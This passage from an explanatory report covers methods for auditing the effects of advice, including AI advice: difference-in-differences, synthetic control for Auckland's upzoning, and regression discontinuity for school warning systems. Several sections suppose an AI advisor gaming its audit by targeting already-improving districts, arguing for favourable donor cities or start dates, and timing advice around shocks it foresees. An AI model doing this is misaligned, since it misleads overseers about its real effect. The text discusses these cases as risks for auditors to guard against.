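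Release without payment rose by 3 to 5 percentage points, and detention before trial fell by about 3 points. Violent reoffending did not increase, but there was weak evidence that nonviolent reoffending rose slightly. As a placebo test, Sloan and colleagues repeated the analysis for 910 earlier dates on which nothing had happened. About 98% of these dates showed a smaller increase in release than the real date did. This is reassuring, but less so than 910 independent tests would be, because tests for neighboring dates use almost the same defendants.

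The effect on release lasted only about two months. Judges and court staff had received training around the time of the launch, and their interest may have worn off. Virginia's judges also appeared to use their checklist less over time, and Stevenson found the same in Kentucky. An audit that ended six weeks after the launch in Travis County would have missed the decline there. A neighboring county without scores could have helped Sloan and colleagues measure how the effect faded, because comparing people booked within days of each other shows only the effect at the start.

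### When places adopt at different times

Advice often spreads gradually. Virginia tried out an earlier checklist in six court circuits before the statewide launch, and Stevenson and Doleac left those circuits out of their main comparison because judges there had already been using a tool. For a long time, many economists would instead have put early and late adopters together in one regression:

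Yᵢₜ = aᵢ + bₜ + δDᵢₜ + eᵢₜ

Here aᵢ is the usual level in district i, bₜ is a change common to all districts in year t, Dᵢₜ is 1 once the district has adopted the advice, and δ is the estimated effect. *Difference-in-Differences with Variation in Treatment Timing* (Goodman-Bacon, 2021) showed that δ is a weighted average of every possible comparison between two groups. Some of these comparisons use districts that have already adopted the advice as controls for districts that adopt later, which is misleading if the effect changes over time.

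Two districts are enough to show the problem. In this example, graduation rates would have stayed constant without the advice.

| District | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early (adopts in year 2) | 70% | 72% | 76% |
| Late (adopts in year 3) | 72% | 72% | 74% |

The advice raises graduation by 2 points in a district's first year of using it and by a total of 6 in the second. From year 1 to year 2, the early district gains 2 points and the late one gains nothing, so the estimate is 2, which is correct. From year 2 to year 3, the late district gains 2 points while the early one gains 4 more, so the estimate is −2. The regression weights the two comparisons equally, so δ is zero, even though the advice helped both districts in every year they used it.

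The error can also make the advice look more effective than it was. If the effect were 6 points in the first year and faded to 2 in the second, the comparisons would give 6 and 10, and δ would be 8, which is larger than the effect in any place or year. Audits of risk scores could realistically run into this problem, since the effects in all three court studies seem to have faded.

Newer methods avoid using earlier adopters as controls. The one in *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods* (Callaway and Sant'Anna, 2021) estimates a separate effect for each group of adopters in each year. For a group that adopts in year g, the effect in year t is:

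(group's average in year t − its average in year g − 1) − (the same change among places that have not adopted)

The auditor then averages these effects, using weights that anyone can inspect. If the example included a third district that never adopted and stayed at 71%, this method would recover the true effects of 2, 6 and 2 points, which average 3.3. The old regression would still give 2. Without the third district, no method of this kind could estimate the effects in year 3, because both districts would have adopted by then. The newer estimates are also wrong if the adopters would have improved faster even without adopting.

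### Why passing a test of earlier trends proves little

Nobody can observe whether trends would have stayed parallel after the advice, so auditors usually check whether they were parallel before it. They estimate how much the gap between adopters and others in each period differs from the gap in the last period before adoption, and see whether the earlier differences are close to zero. Albright did this for Kentucky and found no sign of diverging trends. But the state had changed its scoring method in March 2011, which left fewer than three months of comparable data from before the law. The sudden jump when the law took effect is better evidence than the test, since a gradual trend would not produce one.

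*Pretest with Caution* (Roth, 2022) showed that such tests often miss trends large enough to matter. In the graduation example, the adopters were gaining 2 points a year more than the others before the advice. If the auditor can measure that difference with a standard error of 1.5 points, a conventional test will detect it only about 27% of the time. Otherwise, the auditor will report that the earlier trends were parallel, even though the difference accounts for two thirds of the estimated effect.

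Roth also showed that relying on audits that pass the test can increase the error. If the adopters' graduation rate happens to be low in the last year before the advice, it will hide their earlier progress and make the audit more likely to pass. That low rate is also the baseline for the estimate, so it exaggerates the gain that follows. If chance errors are independent and typically the same size each year, audits that pass in this example will give an average estimate of about 3.3 points, compared with 3 for all audits and a true effect of 1.

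### How large a violation would overturn the result

In *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends*, Rambachan and Roth (2023) suggest asking how far from parallel the trends would have to be to change the conclusion, which is more useful than asking whether they were parallel. Their method gives a range of possible effects instead of a single number.

One version starts from the largest shift between the groups in any earlier year, say 2 points. The auditor assumes that, apart from any real effect, the shift after the advice was at most M times as large. Ignoring chance error, the effect in the first year is then between 3 − 2M and 3 + 2M points. If M is 1, the effect is between 1 and 5 points. The range reaches zero when M is 1.5, so anyone who believes the advice worked has to believe that the trends diverged by less than 1.5 times the largest earlier shift. By the second year the trends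 have had twice as long to diverge, so the range is twice as wide.

The other version suits groups whose outcomes were already diverging steadily. The analyst extends the earlier difference in trends and considers how much that difference could have changed. If the adopters had been gaining 2 points a year on the others, extending that trend leaves an estimated effect of 1 point. A change in the trend of 1 point a year could reduce that effect to zero.

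The full method also allows for chance error, which widens the ranges. But an auditor still has to judge which value of M is reasonable. That depends on what else was happening in the districts, and people who know them may disagree. The earlier record may also be too short to be a guide. In Kentucky, only a shift far larger than any in the preceding weeks could explain away a 15-point jump, but a few stable weeks are weak evidence of how much bail decisions can shift in a year.

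### Anticipation and spillovers

Adopters may start to change before the official date. If the districts in the example began mentoring pupils as soon as they signed the contract, and this raised their baseline from 70% to 71%, the estimate would fall from 3 points to 2. If districts instead dropped their own programs while they waited for the new plan, the baseline would fall and the advice would look better.

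Kentucky's governor signed the bail law about two weeks before Albright's data begin, so the judges could have known about it when they made all the "before" decisions. If some had already become more lenient, the study understates the effect. Travis County did not advertise its start date, but it had run a pilot for a few months, so some defendants in its "before" group had scores. An auditor can avoid these problems by taking the baseline from before the announcement, although an older baseline gives the trends more time to diverge.

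Spillovers bias the estimate by changing the comparison group. The estimate is too low if neighboring districts copy the plan and improve too, and too high if the adopters hire away their neighbors' best teachers and make those districts worse. Part of the dispute over Auckland's housing reform is whether construction merely moved from one part of the city to another. More distant places are less exposed to spillovers but also less similar to the adopters, so auditors can compare adopters with near and distant places separately. A large difference between the estimates would be a warning sign of spillovers, although it could also mean that the distant places were following a different trend.

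### Picking districts that are already improving

An advisor can look better under this method by persuading places that are already improving to adopt its advice. Pupils who pass their ninth-grade courses are more likely to graduate three years later, so an advisor with access to school records could identify a strong class long before it affected the graduation rate. Suppose the advisor pushes its plan hardest in districts where such a class is about to graduate, and those classes would have raised the rate by 4 points anyway. The estimate will be 4 points even if the plan is useless. The earlier graduation rates won't reveal this because they don't include the strong class, and the bounds will be narrow for the same reason.

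To check for this, an auditor can use records from before the advice, including ninth-grade results, to predict each district's graduation rate, and run the same analysis on the predictions. The advice can't have affected them, so any "effect" is selection bias. Sloan and colleagues ran a similar check in Texas. They predicted each defendant's outcome from characteristics such as age and the type of charge, and found no jump in the predictions on the day the scores arrived. But the check can only detect differences that are in the records, and an advisor may have information the auditor lacks.

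Results that the advice should not affect are also worth examining. If attendance improves in a district's elementary schools when the district adopts a plan for its high schools, a new superintendent may be responsible for the attendance gains at both levels.

The auditor should also ask for a dated list of every district the advisor approached, including those that declined. Comparing all the districts that received an offer with those that did not prevents the advisor from counting only the most eager districts. The comparison can still be biased if the advisor chose whom to approach. If someone other than the advisor decides who starts first, districts that have signed up but not yet started are often a better comparison, because they wanted the advice too.

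## Building a comparison for a single city

Difference-in-differences is hard to use when a single large city follows advice, because there may be no similar city to compare it with. Synthetic control addresses this by combining several cities into one comparison. The main example in this section is Auckland, New Zealand, where economists have argued for years about the effects of a 2016 zoning reform. The reform did not come from AI advice, but an auditor of AI advice to a city would face the same problems.

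### Mixing other cities

Suppose city A follows an advisor's plan to retime all its traffic signals at the start of year 4, while cities B and C do not. The table shows the average delay at a junction, in seconds.

| City | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 27 | 29 | 27 | 26 |
| B | 20 | 26 | 22 | 24 |
| C | 40 | 36 | 42 | 44 |
| Synthetic A (70% B, 30% C) | 26 | 29 | 28 | 30 |

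Neither B nor C resembles A, but a mixture of them does. B and C form the donor pool, which is the set of untreated places from which the auditor builds the synthetic city. The auditor gives each donor j a weight wⱼ and chooses the weights that minimize

Σ over the years before the advice of (A's outcome − Σⱼ wⱼ × donor j's outcome)²

The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. With only two donors, the best weight on B is

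w = Σ(A − C)(B − C) ÷ Σ(B − C)² = 630 ÷ 900 = 0.7

The synthetic city's delay then differs from A's by one second in two of the three earlier years and matches it in the other. In year 4 the synthetic city's delay is 30 seconds and A's is 26, so the estimated effect is a reduction of 4 seconds. Comparing A's year 3 with its year 4 would have shown a reduction of only 1 second.

Without the limits on the weights, the formula could put a weight of 3 on one city and −2 on another, which might fit the past closely but predict the future badly. The limits also keep the synthetic city within the range of its donors, and anyone can see which cities make it up. The method still assumes that a mixture that tracked A before the advice would have kept tracking it without the advice, which nobody can test directly.

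Auditors often match on other characteristics as well, such as population growth or income. They then minimize

Σₕ vₕ × (A's value of characteristic h − Σⱼ wⱼ × donor j's value)²

where vₕ is the importance of characteristic h. Analysts usually let a computer choose these importances so that the synthetic city tracks the outcome well in the earlier years, but they still decide which characteristics to include.

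### Pretending that each donor adopted the policy

With one treated city, the usual margins of error are of little use. Auditors instead run a placebo test across cities. They pretend that each donor adopted the policy, build a synthetic version of it from the other donors, and see how large a gap appears. Some cities are hard to match even before the policy, so auditors compare ratios:

(root mean square gap after the policy) ÷ (root mean square gap before it)

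A's ratio is 4 ÷ 0.82, or about 4.9. B can only be matched with C, which is a poor match in every year, so B's ratio is about 1.2. C's ratio is the same, so A ranks first of three. If the advice had done nothing and the adopter had been picked at random, the adopter would still have ranked first one time in three, so the p-value is 1/3.

With two donors, the p-value could not be lower than one third, even if the advice had removed all delay in the city. An auditor needs at least 19 donors to get a p-value of 5%. A low p-value shows that the gap is unusual among these cities, but something other than the advice may have caused it, because cities don't adopt policies at random.

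### Auckland's building boom

In November 2016 Auckland began to allow denser housing, or "upzoned", on about three quarters of its residential land. Permits for new homes rose from about 9,200 in 2015 to 21,000 in 2022. But permits had been rising since 2011, when the city began to recover from a deep slump, and immigration to New Zealand had increased too. Measuring the effect of upzoning therefore requires an estimate of how many permits the city would have issued without it.

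Greenaway-McGrevy and Phillips (2023), in *The Impact of Upzoning on Housing Construction in Auckland*, used difference-in-differences to compare residential areas within the city that the plan upzoned with those it did not. Their data covered 510 neighborhoods from 2010 to 2021. Relative to the other areas, the upzoned ones gained about 32,900 permits after the reform.

Some of those homes might have gone up in the other areas if the reform had not drawn builders away. Permits there rose until 2015 and then fell until 2019. Greenaway-McGrevy and Phillips extended the earlier rise in a straight line to 2021 and treated the shortfall from that line as displaced construction. After subtracting it, they estimated that the reform had produced 26,903 extra permits, about 5% of the city's housing stock.

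The published version corrected a calculation error and lowered the estimate to 21,808. The error was probably in how displaced homes were counted. A home that moves from one group of areas to the other widens the gap between them by two, because one group loses a home and the other gains one. A manuscript from March 2023 subtracts each displaced home only once, and subtracting it twice gives roughly the published figure.

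### The objections

In *The Auckland myth*, published by Fresh Economic Thinking, economists Cameron Murray and Tim Helm objected that the study left out some of the data, including permits from Special Housing Areas. From 2013, developers in these areas could already build under a draft of the new rules if they included some affordable homes. When Murray and Helm put the missing permits back, the sharp upturn in 2016 disappeared, and Auckland's growth looked much like Wellington's.

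They also objected to the straight line. In a later post, which Murray (2024) submitted to a parliamentary committee in New South Wales, they calculated that permits in the study's sample had grown by 12.1% a year before the reform, but the study's counterfactual had them growing by only 5.7% a year afterward. Replacing the line with a curve cut the estimate from about 22,000 extra permits to about 4,500. Adding the missing data and giving each group of areas its own curve made the estimate negative. Murray and Helm didn't believe the reform had reduced building. They argued that you can't tell from a few years of a building cycle where it would have gone next.

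Their broadest objection was that all the areas belonged to one housing market, where builders and buyers could choose among areas. They doubted that a comparison within Auckland could ever work and called for a comparison with other cities.

Greenaway-McGrevy (2023) extended *The Impact of Upzoning on Housing Construction in Auckland* by adding the missing permits and another year of data. He agreed that total permits no longer showed a break in 2016. But much of the earlier growth had come in areas due for upzoning, where some developers were already using the draft rules. He estimated between 27,101 and 36,635 extra permits by 2022, depending on the comparison areas and the start date. Murray and Helm replied that he was still extending a straight line, now using four years of growth from the bottom of a slump to predict the next nine.

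In *Dispelling myths*, Donovan and Maltman (2024) defended the original study. They pointed out that Murray and Helm had counted all the missing permits as upzoned, though many came from areas that had not been upzoned. They added that the straight line was only the midpoint of a range of counterfactuals that allowed for growth of up to 13.68% a year. This is a good defense of the claim that the reform had some effect, but a weaker defense of the figure of 21,808, which depends on the line itself.

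### Comparing Auckland with other cities

*Can zoning reform increase housing construction?* (Greenaway-McGrevy, 2025) made the kind of comparison that Murray and Helm had asked for. Its synthetic control, revised in September 2025, uses permits per thousand residents from 1991 to 2023 and a donor pool of 15 other New Zealand cities and towns. The pool excludes Christchurch, where a 2011 earthquake destroyed many homes and led to a wave of rebuilding, and Warkworth, a town that Auckland's reform covered.

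The resulting synthetic Auckland is 57% Tauranga, 21% Kāpiti Coast, 11% Wellington and 10% Hamilton. In 2021, Auckland issued 12.2 permits per thousand residents, compared with 5.9 for the synthetic city. From 2017 to 2023, Auckland issued 112,277 permits, compared with 60,105 for the synthetic city. The difference of 52,172 permits, or 46.5% of Auckland's total, is the estimated effect of the reform. The largest gap after the reform was 8.2 permits per thousand residents, compared with 2.8 before it, during a boom in downtown apartments in 2002.

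For the placebo test, Greenaway-McGrevy pretended that each of 50 other urban areas had carried out the reform. Auckland had the highest ratio of all 51, which gives a p-value of about 0.02. He then varied the donor pool.

| Donor pool | Years counted | Extra permits | Share of all permits | Auckland's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main version | 2017–2023 | 52,172 | 46.5% | 1st |
| Without Hamilton and Tauranga | 2017–2023 | 52,352 | 46.6% | 2nd |
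| Without Wellington and Kāpiti Coast | 2017–2023 | 47,543 | 42.3% | 1st |
| With eight Australian cities added | 2017–2022 | 44,875 | 46.3% | 5th |

This work answers several of the objections because it counts all permits, does not project a straight-line trend, and compares Auckland with cities that went through the same national economy. It also weakens the comparison with Wellington, which is part of the synthetic city and did not have a boom on the same scale.

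The possibility of an unusually strong rebound is harder to rule out. In 2009 Auckland issued only 2.4 permits per thousand residents, fewer than any donor city except Dunedin. A city that falls further may also recover further. Greenaway-McGrevy tested this by moving the start date back to 2010. The new synthetic city reproduced the slump but little of the recovery, which he took as evidence that an ordinary cycle could not explain the boom. But the recovery began in 2011, two years before anyone could build under the new rules, so the result could also mean that the donor cities are a poor guide to Auckland's recoveries. Still, Auckland did more than recover, and by 2022 it was issuing about 30% more permits per resident than any donor city.

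Another remaining objection is that not every permit adds a home. Builders abandon some projects and demolish old houses to make room for others. Murray and Helm used data on electricity connections to estimate that the number of homes added per 100 permits fell from 77 before 2018 to 69 since 2020. Donovan and Maltman preferred property valuation records, which suggest about 84. The effect is still large under Murray and Helm's figures. If 69% of the real city's permits and 77% of the synthetic city's led to an additional home, the reform added about 31,000 homes in seven years.

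The dispute is unresolved. Donovan and Maltman report that in August 2024 Helm called the results of earlier synthetic control studies of Auckland "utterly implausible". But the 2025 results make it hard to argue that the reform had no effect on permits. The size of the effect is less certain, especially when measured in homes.

### How a synthetic city can mislead

A synthetic control is reliable only if it closely matches the city before the policy. Because the weights can't be negative, no mixture can match a city that is more extreme than all its donors. Greenaway-McGrevy handled Auckland's slump by first subtracting each city's average, so that the method matched ups and downs rather than levels. This improved the fit but made the method rely partly on parallel trends again. A close fit can also mislead, because with three years of data and dozens of donors, some mixture may match by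 luck.

Anything unusual that happens to a heavily weighted donor after the policy starts looks like an effect of the policy. In the traffic example, if roadworks in city B added 5 seconds to its delay in year 4, synthetic A's delay would rise by 3.5 seconds and the advice would seem to have saved 7.5 seconds instead of 4. The standard check is to remove one donor at a time and recalculate. In Auckland, the result changed little even when Greenaway-McGrevy removed Tauranga, which supplied more than half of the synthetic city.

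Spillovers are a risk here too. If Auckland's boom drew builders from Tauranga, Tauranga would have issued fewer permits, and the reform would look more effective than it was. Relocated houses would have the opposite effect, because New Zealanders often move whole houses by truck when a site is redeveloped, and a house that leaves Auckland needs a new permit where it arrives. Greenaway-McGrevy built a synthetic version of each of the four main donors and found no lasting shift in Tauranga or Hamilton, the two nearest to Auckland. Kāpiti Coast fell behind its synthetic version, but this started two years before the reform.

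Analysts can cherry-pick the matching variables. Ferman, Pinto and Possebom (2020), in *Cherry Picking with Synthetic Controls*, used simulations to show that analysts who try several common sets of variables can find significant effects too often where none exist. Suppose an analyst tries six sets, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm is 5% if the six always agree and 30% if no two ever give a false alarm together. When the sets use the same data, the chance is usually in between.

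One safeguard is to match on the outcome in every earlier year. Other variables then have no influence on the weights, so researchers gain nothing by choosing among them. But the synthetic city may differ from the real one in ways that matter later, such as population growth. Greenaway-McGrevy therefore published eight versions, which varied the matching variables, the donor pool and the start date. The estimated share of permits due to the reform ranged from 45.7% to 50.5%.

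The results of his earlier study of rents were less stable. *Can Zoning Reform Reduce Housing Costs?* (Greenaway-McGrevy, 2023) estimated that six years after the reform, rents for three-bedroom homes were 22% to 35% lower than they would have been without it, depending on the version of the analysis. This reduction was statistically significant in every version. The estimated reduction for two-bedroom homes was smaller, and in many versions it was not significant. Someone could have reported only the three-bedroom homes to show that the reform lowered rents, or only the two-bedroom homes to show that it did not.

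### Choosing the donors and the date

An advisor that can influence the donor pool can make its advice look better without changing anything in the city. In the traffic example, suppose the auditor uses only one donor and adjusts for its usual difference from A. The advice appears to save 3 seconds if the donor is B and 6.3 seconds if it is C. The advisor could argue for C by pointing out that A and C are both ports. The auditor might notice that C is a poor match, since its delay fell in year 2 when A's rose, but such choices are harder to spot in a pool of 50 cities.

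Defensible choices of donors can change the estimate in real studies too. In the version of the Auckland study with Australian cities, leaving out Wellington and Kāpiti Coast gives an estimate of 38,711 extra permits, while leaving out Hamilton and Tauranga gives 51,682. The first exclusion is defensible because part of the Wellington area had begun its own upzoning and may have drawn construction from Kāpiti Coast. The second is defensible because Hamilton and Tauranga are close enough to Auckland to have lost builders to it. An advisor who gains from a higher estimate could therefore choose the second and still justify it.

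An advisor paid for each extra permit would also benefit from an early start date. Counting Auckland's reform from 2013 instead of 2016 raises the estimate from 51,000–54,000 extra permits to 66,000–70,000, mostly because it covers three more years. Both dates are reasonable, since some developers could use the draft rules from 2013. The share of permits credited to the reform hardly changes, so paying for the share instead would give the advisor less reason to argue about the date.

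An advisor with good forecasts can also exploit events it expects in donor cities. If it knows that C has scheduled major roadworks for year 4, it can recommend that A act in that year and that the auditor include C. The earlier data would not reveal the problem. Someone other than the advisor should therefore choose both the donors and the date. The auditor also needs a rule, written in advance, for dropping donors that experience a shock. Otherwise the advisor can ask to remove only the donors whose shocks make its results look worse.

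### When one advisor serves most cities

Synthetic control needs donors that the policy has not touched. If the same advisor also serves the donor cities, the estimate becomes

(effect of the advice in A) − (weighted average effect of the advice in the donors)

The table shows what this does to the traffic example. Effects are in seconds of delay, so a negative number is an improvement.

| True effect in A | Average effect in donors | Estimated effect in A |
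|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0 | −4 |
| −4 | −4 | 0 |
| +3 | +3 | 0 |
| 0 | +2 | −2 |

Advice that helps every city equally and advice that harms every city equally both appear to do nothing. In the last row, the advice does nothing for A and worsens results in the donor cities, yet the estimated effect in A is a saving of 2 seconds. This could happen unintentionally, for example if developers tuned the system for one showcase city and made it worse elsewhere. The placebo test would also lose much of its value, because the donors' gaps would include real effects of the advice.

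A milder version of this problem already affects the Auckland research. Hutt City, part of the Wellington urban area, began relaxing its zoning in 2017, and Wellington City upzoned widely in May 2024. Greenaway-McGrevy notes that future updates may have to drop Wellington from the donor pool. If those reforms also increased building, keeping Wellington in the pool makes the estimate for Auckland too low. *A debate over Auckland's 2016 upzoning* mentions that New Zealand later brought in national reforms, although one of the two main parties then seemed to be retreating from them. If every city upzones, later data will show only whether Auckland's version worked better than the others.

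AI advice could spread faster than a zoning reform. An update to the advisor's software might change its recommendations in every city on the same day, and an auditor could not distinguish the effect from a nationwide trend. Cities that have not bought the system may also be affected, because their staff may put the same questions to the same language model. The few cities that avoid the model altogether are likely to be unusual in other ways.

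An auditor can look abroad for donors, but foreign cities may be less similar. When Greenaway-McGrevy added Australian cities, he had to start the data in 2002, and Auckland fell to fifth place in the placebo test, for a p-value of about 0.08. Cities that are still waiting to follow the advice can serve as donors until they start. But if they all start within a year of the first city, no donors will be left to test whether the advice still helps after five years. To measure that, a government would have to keep some cities off the system for the whole five years.

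## Comparing cases just above and just below a cutoff

When every city uses the same advisor, auditors can sometimes still find a comparison inside a single school system or hospital. If the advisor gives each person a score and recommends action only when the score reaches a certain value, people who just reached that value should be very similar to people who just missed it. Economists call comparing these two groups regression discontinuity. Most of the evidence in this section comes from school warning systems for dropout or absence, which use machine-learning scores or simple counts rather than language models.

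### The jump at the cutoff

Suppose an advisor scores pupils from 0 to 100 for their risk of dropping out and recommends a mentor for everyone who scores 60 or more. Of the pupils with mentors, 65% graduate, compared with 94% of the rest. That gap is a poor measure of mentoring's effect, because the mentors went to the pupils most likely to drop out. But pupils who scored 59.9 hardly differ from pupils who scored 60.1. If 78% graduate just below the cutoff and 82% just above it, mentoring probably raised the graduation rate by 4 percentage points.

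Writing X for the score, c for the cutoff and Y for the outcome, the estimate is a difference between two limits:

effect at the cutoff = lim(x↓c) E[Y | X = x] − lim(x↑c) E[Y | X = x]

E[Y | X = x] is the average outcome of people whose score is x. In the first term x approaches the cutoff from above, and in the second it approaches from below. Cattaneo and Titiunik (2021) explain in *Regression Discontinuity Designs* that the difference between the two terms is the effect of the treatment only if average outcomes would otherwise have changed smoothly through the cutoff.

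This design relies on that assumption instead of overlap, so the comparison is cleaner when people follow the advice consistently, even though that ruins most other comparisons. The design also accounts for regression to the mean, since pupils just above and just below the cutoff have had about equally bad years and will tend to recover by about the same amount.

### Fitting a line on each side

Hardly anyone scores exactly 60, so the auditor has to estimate both limits from pupils nearby. The usual way is to fit a straight line on each side:

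Y = α + τD + β(X − c) + γ(X − c)D + e, using only cases where X is within h of c

D is 1 at or above the cutoff and 0 below it. α is the average outcome just below the cutoff, τ is the jump at the cutoff, β is the slope below it, γ is the difference between the two slopes, and e is the gap between a pupil's outcome and the line. This is the equation for an interrupted time series with the score in place of the month. The new element is h, the bandwidth, which sets how far a pupil's score can be from the cutoff for the pupil to be included.

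The bandwidth is how far from the cutoff a pupil can be and still count in the comparison. Widening it brings in more pupils and makes the estimate more precise, but the pupils are less alike and the estimate answers a slightly different question. Stommes, Aronow and Sävje (2021), in *On the reliability of published findings using the regression discontinuity design*, note that no bandwidth is intrinsically correct, which gives analysts room to search for the result they want.

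A wide bandwidth can also create a false jump. Suppose graduation rates are flat below the cutoff and start to curve upward above it, with no jump. If the curve has added 6 points by the edge of the bandwidth and pupils are evenly spread, straight lines fitted to each side will be 1 point apart at the cutoff. Doubling the bandwidth increases this false jump to 4 points. High-order polynomials can follow the curve more closely, but they are unreliable at the ends of the data, and the data on each side end at the cutoff. *The State of Applied Econometrics* (2016) therefore recommends fitting straight lines or simple quadratic curves close to the cutoff rather than a single elaborate curve through all the data.

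### When the cutoff changes treatment for only some people

If everyone above the cutoff gets a mentor and nobody below it does, economists call the design sharp. Advice rarely works that way, because, as *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out, risk scores often only inform a decision that someone else makes. Suppose 70% of pupils just above the cutoff get a mentor and so do 20% of those just below. The design is then fuzzy, and the auditor divides one jump by the other:

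effect of a mentor = jump in graduation ÷ jump in the share with a mentor = 4 ÷ 0.5 = 8 points

This is the average effect for pupils at the cutoff who have a mentor only because their score reached it. This interpretation requires that reaching the cutoff makes no pupil less likely to get a mentor and affects graduation only through mentoring. The second condition fails if learning that they are "high risk" discourages pupils. If that discouragement lowers the graduation rate by 1 point, a mentoring effect of 10 points would be estimated as 8. The undivided jump of 4 points would still be a valid estimate of the recommendation's overall effect, including the discouragement.

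### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

Wisconsin launched its Dropout Early Warning System in 2012. The system uses decision trees and similar models to estimate each middle-school student's chance of graduating from high school on time. Its more than 40 inputs include attendance, test scores, race and family income. Schools mostly see a label of low, moderate or high risk, and the state recommends that they attend to high-risk students first.

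Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, studied about 215,000 students who had received scores in eighth grade. The system puts a margin of error around each student's predicted chance, about 0.03 either way for nearly everyone, and compares the resulting range with a cutoff of 0.785. If the whole range is below the cutoff, the student is labeled high risk, which usually means a predicted chance below about 75.5%. If the whole range is above the cutoff, the student is low risk, and everyone else is moderate risk. About 11% of students are labeled high risk and 6% moderate.

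The labels sort students well. Nearly 97% of low-risk students graduated on time, as did 83% of moderate-risk students and just under 70% of high-risk ones. To learn whether the high-risk label helped, Perdomo and colleagues compared students whose upper score was within 0.01 of the cutoff, in districts that logged on to the system at least once a year. They estimated that being labeled high risk instead of moderate risk raised on-time graduation by 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2 to 11.6). For being labeled moderate risk instead of low risk, the estimate was 2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1).

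Only 1,888 students, fewer than one in a hundred, were close enough to the high-risk line to be included in the comparison. That gave the study less than a 30% chance of detecting a true effect of 4.8 points. Reaching the conventional 80% would take about four times as many students near the line. The result is weak evidence either way. The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm*, which drew on the findings before publication, reported that the system had no effect on high-risk students, but the interval is just as compatible with a gain of 9 points as with none.

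Perdomo and colleagues repeated the analysis with other bandwidths.

| Bandwidth | Students | Estimated gain (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 952 | 5.7 | −4 to 15.5 |
| 0.01 | 1,888 | 4.8 | −2 to 11.6 |
| 0.02 | 3,461 | 2.4 | −2.5 to 7.3 |

Every interval includes zero, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the bandwidth. But the estimate shrinks by more than half from the narrowest bandwidth to the widest, which could be due to chance or to the kind of curve described above.

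The Markup also found that the system was wrong nearly three quarters of the time when it predicted that a student would not graduate on time. That figure doesn't show whether the warnings worked, because a student who graduated on time because of a warning also counts as a false alarm. Even a 5-point gain would account for only a small part of the false alarms.

Even a precise estimate would measure only the effect of the label, because students on both sides of the line attended schools that used the system. If a counselor has a fixed number of hours, students with a high-risk label may get help that would otherwise have gone to those who just missed it. Suppose the label raises a labeled student's chance of graduating by 2.4 points and lowers the chance of a student who just missed it by the same amount. The study would find a gain of 4.8 points, although the system had produced no additional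 graduates.

### Whether individual scores were needed

Perdomo and colleagues also asked whether Wisconsin needed a score for each student. They trained one model on all the state's data and another only on school and district data, such as class size, spending and local income. They then used each model to pick out the 11% at greatest risk among about 40,000 students whose data had not been used to train either one. Of the students picked using individual data, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% of those picked using only school and district data.

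The individual scores were more accurate, but Perdomo and colleagues argue that the difference would not matter in practice. A program that raises the chance of graduating by 5 percentage points can give the full gain to any student whose chance is well below 95%, so either group of 1,000 students would yield about 50 extra graduates. This affects whether the advice improved on what officials could have done without it, because a state doesn't need an algorithm to identify struggling schools such as the five that produced 10% of Wisconsin's dropouts.

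The argument depends on the program working equally well for both groups, which the comparison at the cutoff can't confirm. Students chosen based on their school had better attendance and test scores, so they might respond more readily to the program or need it less. Choosing by school also misses struggling students in successful districts. Perdomo and colleagues warn against applying the result to places with different patterns of segregation, such as New York City.

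### Warnings about absence in Florida

Yusuf Canbolat's 2024 study examined a simpler system in Pasco County, Florida, a dashboard that counts absences but makes no predictions. According to the Strategic Data Project's *Do Early Warning Systems Work?*, the dashboard flags a student as "at risk" after seven absences and "off track" after 18, and staff are then supposed to contact the family. The Hechinger Report's *Tracking student data falls short in combating absenteeism at school* says Canbolat took the flags from 2020–21 and measured attendance the following year.

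Neither flag had a detectable effect on students as a whole. Among students from better-off families, the "off track" flag reduced chronic absence (missing at least 10% of the school year). CEEP's *Early Warning for Whom?* (2024), a policy brief from an Indiana University research center, reports a fall of 1.3 percentage points, or 22%, but the Strategic Data Project reports a fall from 5.9% to 4.0%, or about a third. Poorer students, who made up four fifths of those flagged as off track, did not measurably benefit.

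The finding for better-off students deserves some caution, because two flags and two income groups gave four chances of a result that was due to luck. In Wisconsin, the estimate for students who qualified for free or reduced-price lunch was 2.8 points, which was also smaller than the estimate for everyone. But its interval ran from −5 to 10.6, so we can't tell whether the Florida pattern holds there.

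Canbolat attributes the result to flags that identified students without offering a remedy that suited them. In an interview for *Most Schools Have Early-Warning Systems. Some Kids Are Still Getting Lost* (Sparks, 2024), he mentioned students who work, care for siblings or lack transportation, and suggested that staff had concentrated on the worst cases because there were so many. The dashboard flagged 44% of students across the two categories. Staff would find it hard to give extra attention to almost half a school, which could explain why the "at risk" flag had no effect.

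Later evaluations of similar systems have had mixed results. *Keeping an Eye on Students* found no significant average effect when a German university emailed warnings to students with a high predicted risk of dropping out, though some previously active students signed up for fewer exams and got slightly better grades. *Stabilising Learner Trajectories* (2025) found that support guided by an AI system reduced course failures in higher education but did not help students finish their degrees sooner. That study compared students with similar records instead of using a cutoff, so selection bias could explain part of the result.

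### Sorting across the cutoff

Cattaneo and Titiunik regard precise control over the score, which lets someone choose a side of the cutoff, as the most important threat to the design. Partial control is harmless. For example, pupils can study harder to pass an exam, but luck still decides who lands just above the pass mark rather than just below it.

Suppose a school flags students who reach 18 absences, and that 100 students have 17 absences and 100 have 18. In each group, 40 students have parents who follow their schooling closely, and each of these students will miss 10 days next year. The other 60 will each miss 20. The flag has no effect on attendance. The table shows what happens if the 40 attentive families at 18 object to the flag and the school reclassifies one absence for each student, moving them to 17. It then shows what happens if the school also adds one absence for 40 of the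 other students at 17 so that they qualify for help.

| | Students at 17 | Students at 18 | Days missed next year (17) | Days missed next year (18) | Apparent effect of flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No changes | 100 | 100 | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| 40 moved down | 140 | 60 | 14.3 | 20 | +5.7 |
| 40 moved down, 40 moved up | 100 | 100 | 12 | 20 | +8 |

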